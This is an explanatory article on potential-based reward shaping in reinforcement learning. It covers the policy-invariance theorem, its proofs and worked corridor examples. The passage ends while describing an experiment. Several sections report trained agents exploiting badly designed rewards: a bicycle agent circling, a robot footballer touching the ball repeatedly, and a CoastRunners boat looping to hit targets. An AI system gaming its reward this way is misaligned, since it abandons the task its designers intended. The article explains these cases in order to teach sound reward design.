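# Potential-based reward shaping and the use of value estimates as training signals

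## Rewards, values and the idea of shaping

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, calculated by a rule that the task's designer chooses. Often the natural rule rewards only the finished job, such as winning a game or reaching a destination, so the agent can act for a very long time without any sign of whether it is doing well. Reward shaping adds extra reward along the way. In potential-based reward shaping, the extra reward is the discounted change in some function of the agent's situation. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that extra reward of this form leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

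An estimate of future reward is an obvious candidate for that function, and many learning systems already compute such estimates and train on them at every step. However, the same estimate can do harm when the agent receives it as reward in its own right, so it helps to distinguish rewards from estimates of reward from the start.

### States, policies and values

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s and picks an action a. The environment then moves to a next state s′ with transition probability P(s′|s, a) and gives a reward R(s, a, s′). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. The agent's policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode ends when the agent enters a terminal state, after which it receives no more reward.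 R is the task reward, which defines what the agent is meant to achieve.

Since rewards arrive at different times, the agent needs a way to add them up. The return from a given moment is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

that is, the sum of all rewards from then on, each multiplied by the discount factor γ (a number between 0 and 1) once for every step of delay. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons for discounting. It keeps the sum finite when the interaction never ends, and it favours reaching a goal sooner: with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction breaks off at the next step.

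The value function is the expected return from a state under a given policy:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | start in s, then follow π]

The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a first and follows the policy only afterwards:

Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | start in s, take a, then follow π]

Subtracting one from the other gives the advantage,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

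which measures how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. There may be several optimal policies, but they all share the same values, V* and Q*. An agent that knows Q* can behave optimally by picking, in each state, an action with the highest Q*.

The definition of V involves an endless sum, but a relation between neighbouring states is enough to pin it down. This is the Bellman equation:

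V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ P(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

A state is worth the reward that the next step brings on average, plus the discounted worth of wherever that step leads. For the optimal values a maximum over actions replaces the average over actions:

V*(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV*(s′)]

A learning agent seldom knows the transition probabilities, so it cannot solve these equations directly. What it has is a value estimate, for which the literature uses the same letter V, and a stream of experience to check it against. After a single step from s to s′ with reward r, the temporal-difference error, or TD error, is

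δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The temporal-difference (TD) error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), is how much better or worse a step turned out than the estimate V(s). Temporal-difference learning repeatedly adds a fraction of δ to V(s). The TD error is also a noisy measurement of the advantage. If V is the policy's true value function, then the average of r + γV(s′) after action a is Q(s, a) by definition, so the average of δ is the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s).

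### A corridor with three states

In an example corridor, states 1, 2 and 3 lie in a row and lead to a terminal goal, G. The agent can go left or right, but going left in state 1 leaves it in state 1. The discount factor is 0.9. The reward is 1 for entering G and 0 for every other move.

We can compute the optimal values with the Bellman equation by working back from the goal. No reward is available after G, so V*(G) = 0. A step right from state 3 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, so V*(3) = 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1. A step right from state 2 gives no reward but leads to state 3, so V*(2) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Similarly, V*(1) = 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

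| State | V* | Q* of going right | Q* of going left | Advantage of going left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.729 | −0.081 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 | −0.171 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | −0.19 |
| G | 0 | none | none | none |

Going right has an advantage of zero in every state because the optimal policy always goes right. Going left wastes one step in state 1 and two steps elsewhere, one to move back and one to return. G has a value of zero, even though it is the goal, because the agent receives the reward on entering G and a value includes only future rewards.

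Values depend on the policy as well as the task. An agent that chooses left and right with equal probability faces the same rewards, but its values for states 1, 2 and 3 are only about 0.43, 0.52 and 0.74, because it takes longer on average to reach G. Values also depend on the discount factor. Murphy varies γ in a very similar three-state grid, and the same can be done here. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, so the only action with a positive Q* is going right from state 3. With γ = 1, every action in every state has a Q* of exactly 1, since the agent can always reach G later, so the values no longer favor reaching G sooner.

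Rewards define the goal, while values predict how much reward will follow. In the corridor, entering state 3 gives no reward, but state 3 has the highest value because the reward at G is one step away. Without that reward, all the values would be zero.

An agent can use the rewards it receives to correct a wrong value estimate, but it cannot correct a wrong reward. Suppose the agent's table has the entry V(1) = 5, which is far too high, and the other entries are correct. The first step from state 1 to state 2 produces a TD error of 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 5 = −4.19, so the update lowers the entry. Now suppose instead that the designer makes a mistake and the environment pays 5 for every move to the left. The agent cannot discover this mistake through experience, because it has nothing to compare the reward with. It will learn accurate values for the wrong task and keep moving left.

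### Why sparse reward makes learning slow

The corridor has a sparse reward, meaning that R is zero for almost every state and action. This hardly matters with three states, but in a longer task it can prevent learning altogether, because an untrained agent has to reach the goal by chance before it has anything to learn from.

How long an agent moving at random takes to reach G depends on the structure of the task. From state 1 of the three-state corridor, it needs 12 steps on average, though three would be enough. In a corridor of n states the average is n(n + 1), or 10,100 steps for a hundred states. That is wasteful but bearable, and a wrong move in a corridor sets the agent back only one state. If every move to the left sent it back to state 1, the average would be 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 steps, which is 14 for three states and more than two million for twenty. Similarly, Parr (2024) notes in the lecture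 slides *Shaping* that a teacher who rewards an animal or child only for completing a complicated task may never give a reward.

Learning is still slow after the agent first reaches the goal. Suppose all the estimates start at zero, the agent walks straight to the right in every episode, and it replaces V(s) by r + γV(s′) after each step. In the first episode, the TD error is 0 on the moves from state 1 to state 2 and from state 2 to state 3, and 1 on entering G, so only V(3) changes. The second episode raises V(2) to 0.9, and the third raises V(1) to 0.81. Because the information moves back one state per episode, a corridor of a hundred states would need a hundred successful episodes before the starting state had a value above zero. Methods that learn from the whole return of an episode avoid this delay by updating every state on the path at once, but in less orderly environments their targets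 vary a good deal from one episode to the next. They also have no reward to learn from until the agent has found G.

### From pigeons to shaping terms

The word "shaping" comes from animal trainers, who had met this difficulty before. Peterson, in *The World's First Look at Shaping*, traces the technique to a day in 1943 when the psychologist B. F. Skinner and his students Keller Breland and Norman Guttman taught a pigeon to bowl in a flour mill near downtown Minneapolis. They waited a long time for the bird to swat a small wooden ball down a miniature alley with its beak, but it showed no sign of doing so. They then rewarded anything that faintly resembled a swipe, at first perhaps only a look at the ball, and within minutes the pigeon was knocking the ball about.

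The term first appeared in print in 1951, in Skinner's *How to Teach Animals*, which compares the trainer's work to a sculptor's work with a lump of clay. Skinner explains how to get a dog to touch the handle of a low cupboard with its nose. If the dog sits still, the trainer starts by rewarding any movement. The trainer then rewards the dog for turning towards the cupboard, then only for moving nearer to it, and then only for bringing its nose close to the handle. Skinner estimates that a beginner needs about five minutes. According to Peterson, Skinner had probably never trained a dog this way when he wrote the article, but the following year he did so in front of a magazine's photographer and had a Dalmatian running up a wall within twenty minutes.

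Psychologists define shaping, in the words of *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep*, as "differential reinforcement of successive approximations to a target response". The reinforcement is "differential" because the trainer stops rewarding earlier approximations as the standard rises. Once the dog is walking towards the cupboard, merely facing it earns nothing, and eventually only the finished act brings food. Skinner also shows how the method goes wrong when nobody controls the standard. A busy mother who answers her child only when it raises its voice is rewarding loudness. As she gets used to each new level, she answers only when the child is louder still.

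Skinner's instructions contain a further parallel. Food arrives too late to mark the exact movement that earned it, since a delay of even one second destroys much of the effect. The trainer therefore sounds a toy clicker at the right instant and gives the food straight afterwards. The click comes to work as a reward because food has reliably followed it. In the terms used above, it began as a prediction, closer to a value than to a reward, and it stays accurate only if the trainer keeps giving food after it.

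Reinforcement learning took over the intermediate rewards and mostly left out the trainer. Constant adjustment may be practical, even satisfying, with a pet or a child, as Parr observes, but it is not clear that anyone can or should do it with an algorithm. The designer usually writes down a fixed rule before training starts. The agent then learns from

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + F(s, a, s′)

where F is the shaping term, the extra reward added to the task reward during training. In the corridor, F might pay 0.1 for every step to the right. The very first such step would then produce a TD error above zero, long before the agent had seen G, and the early wandering would have some direction to it.

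Under a fixed rule, the agent keeps receiving the extra reward indefinitely. A dog that went on getting food for facing the cupboard would have little reason to touch the handle. Likewise, the agent maximises R′ rather than R, and it cannot tell from experience which part of the reward was added only as encouragement. Parr requires a shaping term to make the problem easier to solve and to ensure that the optimal policy for R′ is also optimal for R. Designers with some knowledge of the task can often meet the first requirement, but plausible ideas can still fail the second, as when a bicycle agent rewarded for balancing collects its bonus by riding in circles.

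Shaping is policy-invariant if the optimal policies are the same with the shaping term F as without it. Checking this by solving the task both ways would defeat the purpose, because the designer would then already have the optimal policy and no use for shaping. A useful guarantee must therefore depend only on the form of F and hold for any transition probabilities, since the designer does not know them. The question is which forms of F meet this condition.

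## The theorem and its two directions

Only one form of F meets the condition. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* calls a shaping term potential-based if some function Φ, the potential, gives each state a number such that

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for every transition. On each step the agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. The action does not appear on the right-hand side, and Φ may be any function of the state, sensible or not.

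For given states, actions and discount factor, the theorem makes two claims:

- Sufficiency: if F is potential-based, then for all transition probabilities P and every task reward R, the optimal policies for R + F are exactly the optimal policies for R.
- Necessity: if F is not potential-based, then there are transition probabilities P and a task reward R for which no optimal policy for R + F is optimal for R.

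The theorem assumes a finite number of states. If γ = 1, it also assumes that every policy eventually reaches a terminal state. Terminal states must have a potential of zero, as the goal G does in the examples below.

The sufficiency half has a forerunner outside reinforcement learning. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping* (2025), Porteus established a similar result in 1975 and called it the transformation method.

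### Adding up the extra rewards

The shortest proof of sufficiency adds up everything the shaping term pays. Suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T. With the usual discounting, its shaping rewards come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of each state along the way appears twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and with a minus sign when it leaves. Both terms carry the same power of γ, so they cancel, and only the two ends remain. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. If the agent carries on forever and γ is below 1, then γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero, which leaves

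return with shaping = return without shaping − Φ(s₀)

The agent cannot influence its starting state, so every policy loses the same amount. The policy with the highest return before shaping still has the highest return afterwards. The calculation holds for each trajectory and does not use the transition probabilities, so the designer does not need to know them.

The argument needs Φ to be bounded. A finite set of states guarantees this, but Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (*Calculus on MDPs*, 2022) warn that an infinite set does not. Suppose the states 0, 1, 2, … form an endless row, γ is 0.9 and state n has the potential 1/0.9ⁿ. An agent that keeps walking right gets a shaping reward of zero on every step. An agent that stays in state 0 loses 0.1 on every step, a discounted total of 1. The shaping term favours walking regardless of the task reward, because the potential grows as fast as the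 discounting shrinks it.

### The same result from the Bellman equation

Telescoping compares whole trajectories. The proof in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* works on the Bellman equation instead, and so shows what happens to each action in each state. The optimal action values of the original task satisfy

Q*(s, a) = Σₛ′ P(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′)]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the square brackets. The probabilities sum to 1, so −Φ(s) can move inside the sum. Φ(s′) does not depend on the next action a′, so −γΦ(s′) can move inside the maximum. The result is

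Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = Σₛ′ P(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

The term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is F, so the equation is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with Q* − Φ in place of the action values. For γ below 1, that equation has only one solution, so Q* − Φ is the optimal action-value function of the shaped task. Shaping therefore subtracts the same number, Φ(s), from the optimal value of every action in state s, which leaves the best action unchanged.

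Nothing in this depends on the policy being optimal. With an average over the policy's actions in place of the maximum, the same steps give, for every policy,

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

where the primes mark the values in the shaped task. Subtracting the second line from the first removes Φ altogether:

A′(s, a) = A(s, a)

Shaping changes values but not advantages. In the corridor, going left in state 3 has an advantage of −0.19 for the optimal policy, whatever the potential.

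These identities give a stronger result than the theorem. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from every policy's value in state s, so the difference in value between any two policies stays the same. Shaping therefore preserves the ranking of all policies, including suboptimal ones. It also preserves near-optimality, which matters in practice because training seldom ends with an exactly optimal policy. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) extends the theorem to potentials that depend on the agent's whole history, and proves that an agent falls short of the best possible return by less than ε with shaping if and only if it does so without.

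The same subtraction works when several agents learn at once. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, give each player a potential of its own. Each player's values at an equilibrium then fall by its own potential, and the Nash equilibria stay where they were. (A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no player gains by deviating alone.)

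### A bad potential in the corridor

A deliberately unhelpful potential makes a good test. Let Φ(2) = 5 and let Φ be zero everywhere else, so that the potential is high in the middle of the corridor and gives the agent no information about the goal. With γ = 0.9, each move now has the following reward.

| Move | Task reward | Shaping term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 2 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
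| 2 to 1 | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| 2 to 3 | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| 3 to 2 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 to G | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The agent gains nothing overall by turning back in state 3. It gets 4.5 for turning back and only 1 for finishing, but turning back puts it in state 2, where it loses 5 when it leaves again. Discounted by one step, that loss is worth 4.5, which exactly cancels the gain.

Starting from state 2, an agent that walks straight to the goal earns −5 + 0.9 × 1 = −4.1. An agent that shuttles between states 2 and 3 forever earns

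−5 + 0.9 × 4.5 − 0.81 × 5 + 0.729 × 4.5 − … = −5

Finishing is better by 0.9, which is what it was worth before shaping. The other values also match the identities. In state 2, the optimal action value is now −4.1 for going right and −4.271 for going left. Each is exactly 5 lower than before, so the gap between them is still 0.171. For the agent that picks left and right at random, the value of state 2 drops from about 0.52 to about −4.48, which is still about 0.38 below the optimal value.

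Without discounting, the shaping rewards around any cycle sum to zero, so an agent gains nothing by going in circles. Parr offers this as the intuition for the undiscounted case. With discounting, a loop of k steps that starts and ends in s has a shaping total of (γᵏ − 1)Φ(s), which is positive if Φ(s) is negative. If Φ(2) were −5 instead of 5, every round trip from state 2 to state 3 and back would have a total of 0.95. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, states more carefully that single steps around a cycle may have positive shaping rewards, but no policy can raise its shaped return by looping. With Φ(2) = −5, moving between states 2 and 3 forever gives a shaped return of 5, while walking to the goal gives the same 5 on the first step plus 0.9 for reaching the goal.

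However, the guarantee applies only to the whole return. With the original Φ(2) = 5, the shuttling agent's running total is −0.95 after two steps, which looks much better than −4.1. The total is still −4.07 after 16 steps and stays below −4.1 only from the 17th step on. An agent that plans only a few steps ahead can therefore choose the wrong actions. *BAMDP Shaping* shows that an agent that maximises its return over k steps loses at most 2γᵏ times the largest absolute potential, measured in task reward over those k steps.

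The theorem also does not guarantee fast learning. An agent in state 3 whose estimates all start at zero will at first prefer the reward of 4.5 for turning back, and must learn how poor the returns from state 2 are before it heads for the goal. Parr notes that a terrible shaping function can slow convergence and waste exploration, but that the damage is limited because the optimal policy is unchanged.

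### Why no other form is always safe

If a shaping term is not the discounted change in any potential, it must somewhere give different rewards to options that a potential-based term would reward equally. For some choice of environment and task reward, this difference makes the agent prefer the wrong option.

The simplest case is a shaping term that depends on the action. Suppose F adds 3 to the reward when action a takes the agent from s to s′, and 1 when action b makes the same move. We can then choose an environment in which both actions lead from s to s′ with certainty, and a task reward that is 1 for b and 0 for a. The two actions have the same consequences afterwards, so b is better by 1. With shaping, the reward is 3 for a and 2 for b, so every optimal policy for the shaped task takes the wrong action. Jenner and colleagues prove in general that a shaping term can preserve the optimal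 policies only if it gives the same reward for every action that makes the same move.

A term can ignore the action and still fit no potential. For this case Lu and colleagues, whose proof follows the one from 1999, use three states. From s₁ the agent can go directly to s₃ or take a detour through s₂, and once it reaches s₃ it stays there. Assume for simplicity that F pays nothing for staying in s₃. (*BAMDP Shaping* does without this assumption by carrying along the endless sum of payments for staying.) Then a potential for F, if there were one, would have to be zero in s₃, and the move from any state s to s₃ would pay −Φ(s). So there is only one candidate:

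Φ(s) = −F(s, s₃)

Since F is not potential-based, the candidate must fail for some pair of states, and we can choose s₁ and s₂ to be such a pair. Let Δ be the amount by which it fails:

Δ = F(s₁, s₂) − [γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)]

Putting in the definition of Φ turns this into

Δ = [F(s₁, s₂) + γF(s₂, s₃)] − F(s₁, s₃)

which is the shaping total of the detour minus that of the direct route. The failure of the candidate and the difference between the routes are the same number.

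Now let the task reward be Δ/2 for the direct route and zero for everything else. If Δ is positive, the direct route is better by Δ/2 in the original task, but the detour gets Δ more from shaping and ends up ahead by Δ/2. If Δ is negative, the detour is better in the original task, but shaping makes the agent take the direct route. Any reward for the direct route strictly between zero and Δ would also work.

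For example, suppose F gives a reward of 1 for every move among these states until the agent has settled in s₃, as a designer might do to encourage activity. With γ = 0.9, the shaping reward totals 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 on the detour and 1 on the direct route, so Δ = 0.9. Now suppose the task reward is 0.45 for the direct route and 0 for the detour. The direct route is better for the task, but after shaping the totals are 1.45 for the direct route and 1.9 for the detour, so the agent takes the detour.

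### How much the converse claims

The necessity half states that for every shaping term that lacks a potential, there is some environment and some task reward for which the term does harm. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* says in its abstract that, without further assumptions about the decision process, any other transformation "may yield suboptimal policies". This clause does not say that all useful shaping signals must be potential-based, though Bahrpeyma notes that people sometimes read it that way.

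The bonus of 0.1 for every step to the right has no potential, but it does no harm in the corridor as it stands. Staying in state 1 earns no bonus, so a potential would need Φ(1) = 0. The step from state 2 to state 1 also earns no bonus, so Φ(2) would have to be 0 too. The step from state 1 to state 2 would then earn nothing, but it earns 0.1. The agent still finishes, because walking to the goal from state 2 earns 0.1 + 0.9 × 1.1 = 1.09, while moving back and forth between states 2 and 3 collects the bonus on every other step and earns 0.1/(1 − 0.81), or about 0.53.

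If the reward for G is only 0.3, finishing from state 2 yields 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46, while shuttling still yields about 0.53. The best policy for the original task is unchanged, but the shaped agent never enters G. This happens whenever the reward for G is below about 0.37. A designer who knows the corridor and the reward can calculate this threshold and use the bonus safely. Without that knowledge, the designer cannot be sure the bonus is safe, and this is the case in which the theorem singles out potentials.

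Most designers know only part of how the environment behaves. They may know that a robot moves only between neighbouring squares of a grid, but not where the walls are. The 1999 converse does not cover them, because it allows environments in which any action can lead from any state to any other, so its counterexample might need a jump that the grid rules out. Jenner and colleagues close most of this gap. They start from a list of possible transitions and require only that, wherever two different next states are possible, the list contains different actions leading to them, so that the agent might have a choice. Under this condition, potential-based terms with a bounded potential are still the only ones that preserve the optimal policies for every task reward in every environment consistent with the list.

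The corridor satisfies the condition, and its list of possible transitions fully determines its dynamics. Knowing those dynamics therefore does not widen the choice of safe shaping terms. The step bonus was safe because it relied on knowing the size of the goal reward.

F can fail the condition and still be harmless when it rewards a chance event that the agent cannot influence. Suppose every episode begins with a coin toss, and F adds 1 for heads. Two trajectories from the same start can then have different totals of F, so F has no bounded potential. But the bonus doesn't change which policies are optimal, because no policy can affect the toss.

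One other change to the reward is always safe, which is to multiply the whole task reward by a positive number k. This multiplies all returns and advantages by k and leaves their order alone. Combined with shaping, it gives the general form

R′(s, a, s′) = kR(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with k > 0

Rescaling the reward does not contradict the necessity claim, because that claim is about an F that stays fixed while R varies. Doubling the corridor's reward amounts to adding an F that gives 1 for entering G. This F does not come from a potential, and it is safe only because it copies the task reward. In a task where entering G gives a reward of −0.5, the same F would raise the total to +0.5 and so reward the agent for entering a state it should avoid.

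If a task never ends, adding a constant c to every reward is potential-based shaping with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state, since γΦ − Φ is then c. In a task that can end, the constant also rewards or punishes the agent for prolonging the episode, so it can change which policy is optimal.

### Shaping as a gradient

The word "potential" comes from physics, and Jenner and colleagues make the comparison mathematical. If each state is a point and each possible transition is an arrow, a potential Φ assigns a number to each point, like the heights on a map, and a reward function assigns a number to each arrow. They define the gradient of Φ as the reward function that assigns γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the arrow from s to s′. Without the γ, this is the difference in height. The return along a trajectory corresponds to a line integral, which adds up a quantity along a path. The sum telescopes, much as a hiker's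 net climb depends only on where the walk starts and ends. With discounting, two finite trajectories with the same endpoints are guaranteed to have the same total only if they also have the same number of steps.

In physics a force is conservative if the work it does depends only on the end points. Endless trajectories have no end point, so Jenner and colleagues call a reward function conservative if any two endless trajectories from the same state have the same total. They prove that, for bounded rewards and γ below 1, the conservative reward functions are exactly the gradients of bounded potentials. One direction is telescoping. For the other, let Φ(s) be minus the total along any endless trajectory from s. All of them give the same answer, so we may pick one that goes to s′ first. Its total is F(s, a, s′) plus γ times the total from s′, or in symbols

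−Φ(s) = F(s, a, s′) − γΦ(s′)

which rearranges to F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Another way to understand what makes a shaping term F safe is to consider an agent that receives F and no task reward. Jenner and colleagues show that F preserves the optimal policies for every task reward and every permitted environment if and only if this agent would have no reason to prefer any policy to any other. If the task reward is zero, all policies are optimal, and a safe F must keep them all optimal. Conversely, if all policies earn the same from F, adding it to a task reward changes every policy's return by the same amount. A term that always preserves the set of optimal policies therefore also preserves the ranking of all the others.

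We can test locally whether a potential exists, since comparing endless trajectories is impractical. Jenner and colleagues define a diamond as a pair of two-step paths with the same start and end, and the curl of a reward function on a diamond as the difference between the two paths' totals. A gradient has zero curl on every diamond. In the corridor, the paths from state 2 to state 1 and back and from state 2 to state 3 and back form a diamond. Under the bad potential, both have a shaping total of −5 + 0.9 × 4.5 = −0.95, so the curl is zero. Under the step bonus, the total is 0.09 through state 1 and 0.1 through state 3. This difference of 0.01 shows that no potential exists for the step bonus.

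A non-zero curl always rules out a potential, but zero curl proves that one exists only if any two transitions out of the same state can continue to a common state on the next step, forming a diamond. The corridor fails this condition at state 3, because an agent that has entered G stays there and an agent that has stepped back to state 2 cannot reach G in one move. A bonus of 1 for entering G therefore has zero curl on every diamond in the corridor, even though an agent that finishes collects it and an agent that shuttles forever does not.

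## How other shaping terms are exploited

In the three-state counterexample, the agent gains from the badly shaped detour only once. If the agent can return to its starting state, it can collect the same gain on every lap. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* traces some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to shaping terms that are not derived from a potential. The best known example is an agent that rode a bicycle in circles.

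### Profit around a loop

Suppose a loop takes k steps, and the shaping rewards along one lap have a discounted total of L. The second lap is then worth γᵏL, the third γ²ᵏL, and so on, so going round forever is worth

L + γᵏL + γ²ᵏL + … = L/(1 − γᵏ)

For a two-step loop, this is about 5L when γ = 0.9, 50L when γ = 0.99 and 500L when γ = 0.999. With no discounting, the total grows without limit for any L above zero.

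With a potential-based shaping term, an agent receives the same total shaping reward whether it loops forever or walks to the goal. If the shaping term F is not potential-based, looping may yield more, and the agent abandons the goal once the extra shaping reward exceeds the task reward it gives up.

Designers usually create such a loop by rewarding progress and forgetting to penalize its reversal. Klassen's 2016 presentation of *Policy invariance under reward transformations* has an undiscounted example. A bicycle moves along a row of states towards a goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, and every step that doesn't reach it gives −1. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward and a step back now total 2 − 1 = 1, so the agent always does better by making one more round trip before it finishes. Raising the goal reward to a million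 would not help, since the extra round trip would still add 1. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each step back, the round trip totals 2 − 4 = −2, the same as without shaping.

### A bicycle, a ball and a boat

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle while riding it to a particular place. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, and they noted that their reward function encouraged this behaviour.

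On each lap of a circle with radius r around the start, the bicycle gets 2r closer to a distant goal and then 2r further away. If the bonus is proportional to the distance gained and moving away isn't penalised, a lap with a radius of 20 metres earns the bonus for 40 metres of progress, even though the bicycle ends where it began. Since the lap is 2πr long, circling earns 1/π, or about a third, as much per metre as riding straight to the goal. But the straight ride ends at the goal, while the bicycle can keep circling. Without discounting, circling earns as much bonus as the whole straight ride after about three times the distance, and further laps earn more.

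In the version that Parr teaches, the bonus is for balancing. This produces a loop for a different reason, because the agent earns something for every moment upright and so gains by staying on the road as long as possible. It may also avoid turning towards the goal if a turn risks a fall. Parr also describes a robot footballer that receives a reward for scoring and an extra reward for getting to the ball. It "vibrates" against the ball, touching it repeatedly, and never tries to score. If γ is 0.99 and the robot touches the ball on every second step, a bonus of 0.02 per touch is already worth as much as a goal with a reward of 1. Parr thinks adjusting the size of each reward might fix the bicycle example, but calls this tricky in practice.

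*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, describes an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players score by hitting targets along the route and earn nothing directly for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent finished the race. Instead, the agent drove in a large circle in an isolated lagoon, repeatedly knocking over three targets and timing its movements to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

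*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy because it was not potential-based. The loop is certainly the kind that such a reward allows, since the targets reappear and the agent loses no reward by going back to them. But OpenAI's account mentions no separate reward for finishing the race, and the score was the whole reward. Replacing the score with the discounted change in a potential would have removed the gain from circling in the lagoon, but it would also have made every policy equally good. Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies under a task reward, so the designer must first supply a reward for finishing the race.

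### How large a bonus has to be

The step bonus of 0.1 did no harm in the corridor when the goal reward was 1. To find out where the harm begins, let the bonus be b for every step to the right. An agent in state 3 gets 1 + b for finishing. If it shuttles between states 3 and 2, it gets nothing for stepping back, then b for returning, and so on:

0.9b + 0.9³b + 0.9⁵b + … = 0.9b/0.19 ≈ 4.74b

Shuttling is better when 4.74b is greater than 1 + b, or when b exceeds 0.19/0.71, about 0.27. With b = 0.2, finishing is worth 1.2 and shuttling 0.95, so the agent finishes. With b = 0.3, finishing is worth 1.3 and shuttling 1.42, so the agent never enters G. The threshold is the same from states 1 and 2, because the agent collects the bonus all the way to state 3 before it has to choose.

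For other discount factors the threshold is (1 − γ²)/(γ + γ² − 1), which falls quickly as γ approaches 1. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.021 is enough. An agent with γ below about 0.62 finishes however large the bonus is, because it gets b at once for entering G, and the later bonuses, after discounting, are worth less than b in total.

The size of a shaping term matters as well as its form. Many hand-tuned bonuses that are not derived from a potential function are probably small enough to be harmless, but the safe size depends on the goal reward, the discount factor and the shortest loop in the environment.

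### Paying a value as a level

A cautious designer might base the bonus on better information than "right is good". The best information about where to go is the optimal value function, V*. Suppose the designer knows V* exactly and gives the agent a bonus equal to the value of each state it enters, F = V*(s′). The right-hand column of the table shows the alternative, where the bonus is the discounted change in V*. Both columns include the task reward.

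| Move | Value paid as a level: R + V*(s′) | Value paid as a change: R + γV*(s′) − V*(s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.81 | −0.081 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 to 1 | 0.81 | −0.171 |
| 2 to 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 to 2 | 0.9 | −0.19 |
| 3 to G | 1 | 0 |

When the value is paid as a level, finishing from state 3 is worth 1, since V*(G) is zero. Shuttling between 3 and 2 is worth

(0.9 + 0.9 × 1)/(1 − 0.81) = 1.8/0.19 ≈ 9.5

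Even an agent that stands against the wall in state 1 forever collects 0.81/0.1 = 8.1, while walking from there to the goal earns only 2.61. Any of these ways of not finishing earns the agent more than reaching the goal, even though every value in the table is correct.

When the agent receives the change instead, each move back to state 2 gives a reward of −0.19 and each step forward again gives 0. Shuttling forever from state 3 gives a total of −0.19/0.19 = −1, while finishing gives 0, so finishing is better by 1, as in the original task.

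Rewarding the agent with the level of V* is a bad objective, even though V* predicts reward perfectly, because it counts the same future reward repeatedly. V*(3) = 1 predicts a single reward, which the agent receives on entering G. If the agent receives this amount on every visit to state 3, it can keep collecting it only by staying out of G, where these rewards stop. Rewarding the change in V* is harmless because it subtracts the value of state 3 when the agent leaves.

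Raising the goal reward helped with the step bonus, but it doesn't help here. If G is 10, all the values are ten times larger too, and shuttling still earns about 9.5 times as much as finishing. The designer could instead give the agent only a fraction w of the value. In this corridor, finishing is optimal if w is below 0.19/1.8, or about 0.106. With γ = 0.99, the limit drops to about 0.01. The limit is always close to 1 − γ, so the designer has to use a smaller fraction when the agent gives more weight to the distant future.

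### An experiment that used both forms

Edwards and Isbell (2019), in *Perceptual Values from Observation*, trained agents on a learned value function in two ways, one using its level and the other its change. They started from recordings of experts, which show states but neither actions nor rewards. They assumed that each recording ends at a goal worth 1, labelled every earlier state with 1 discounted once for each step remaining, and trained a neural network to predict the label from the image. In the corridor, this procedure would give G a value of 1 and states 3, 2 and 1 the values 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. (G has a value here because Edwards and Isbell attach the reward to being at the goal rather than to entering it.)

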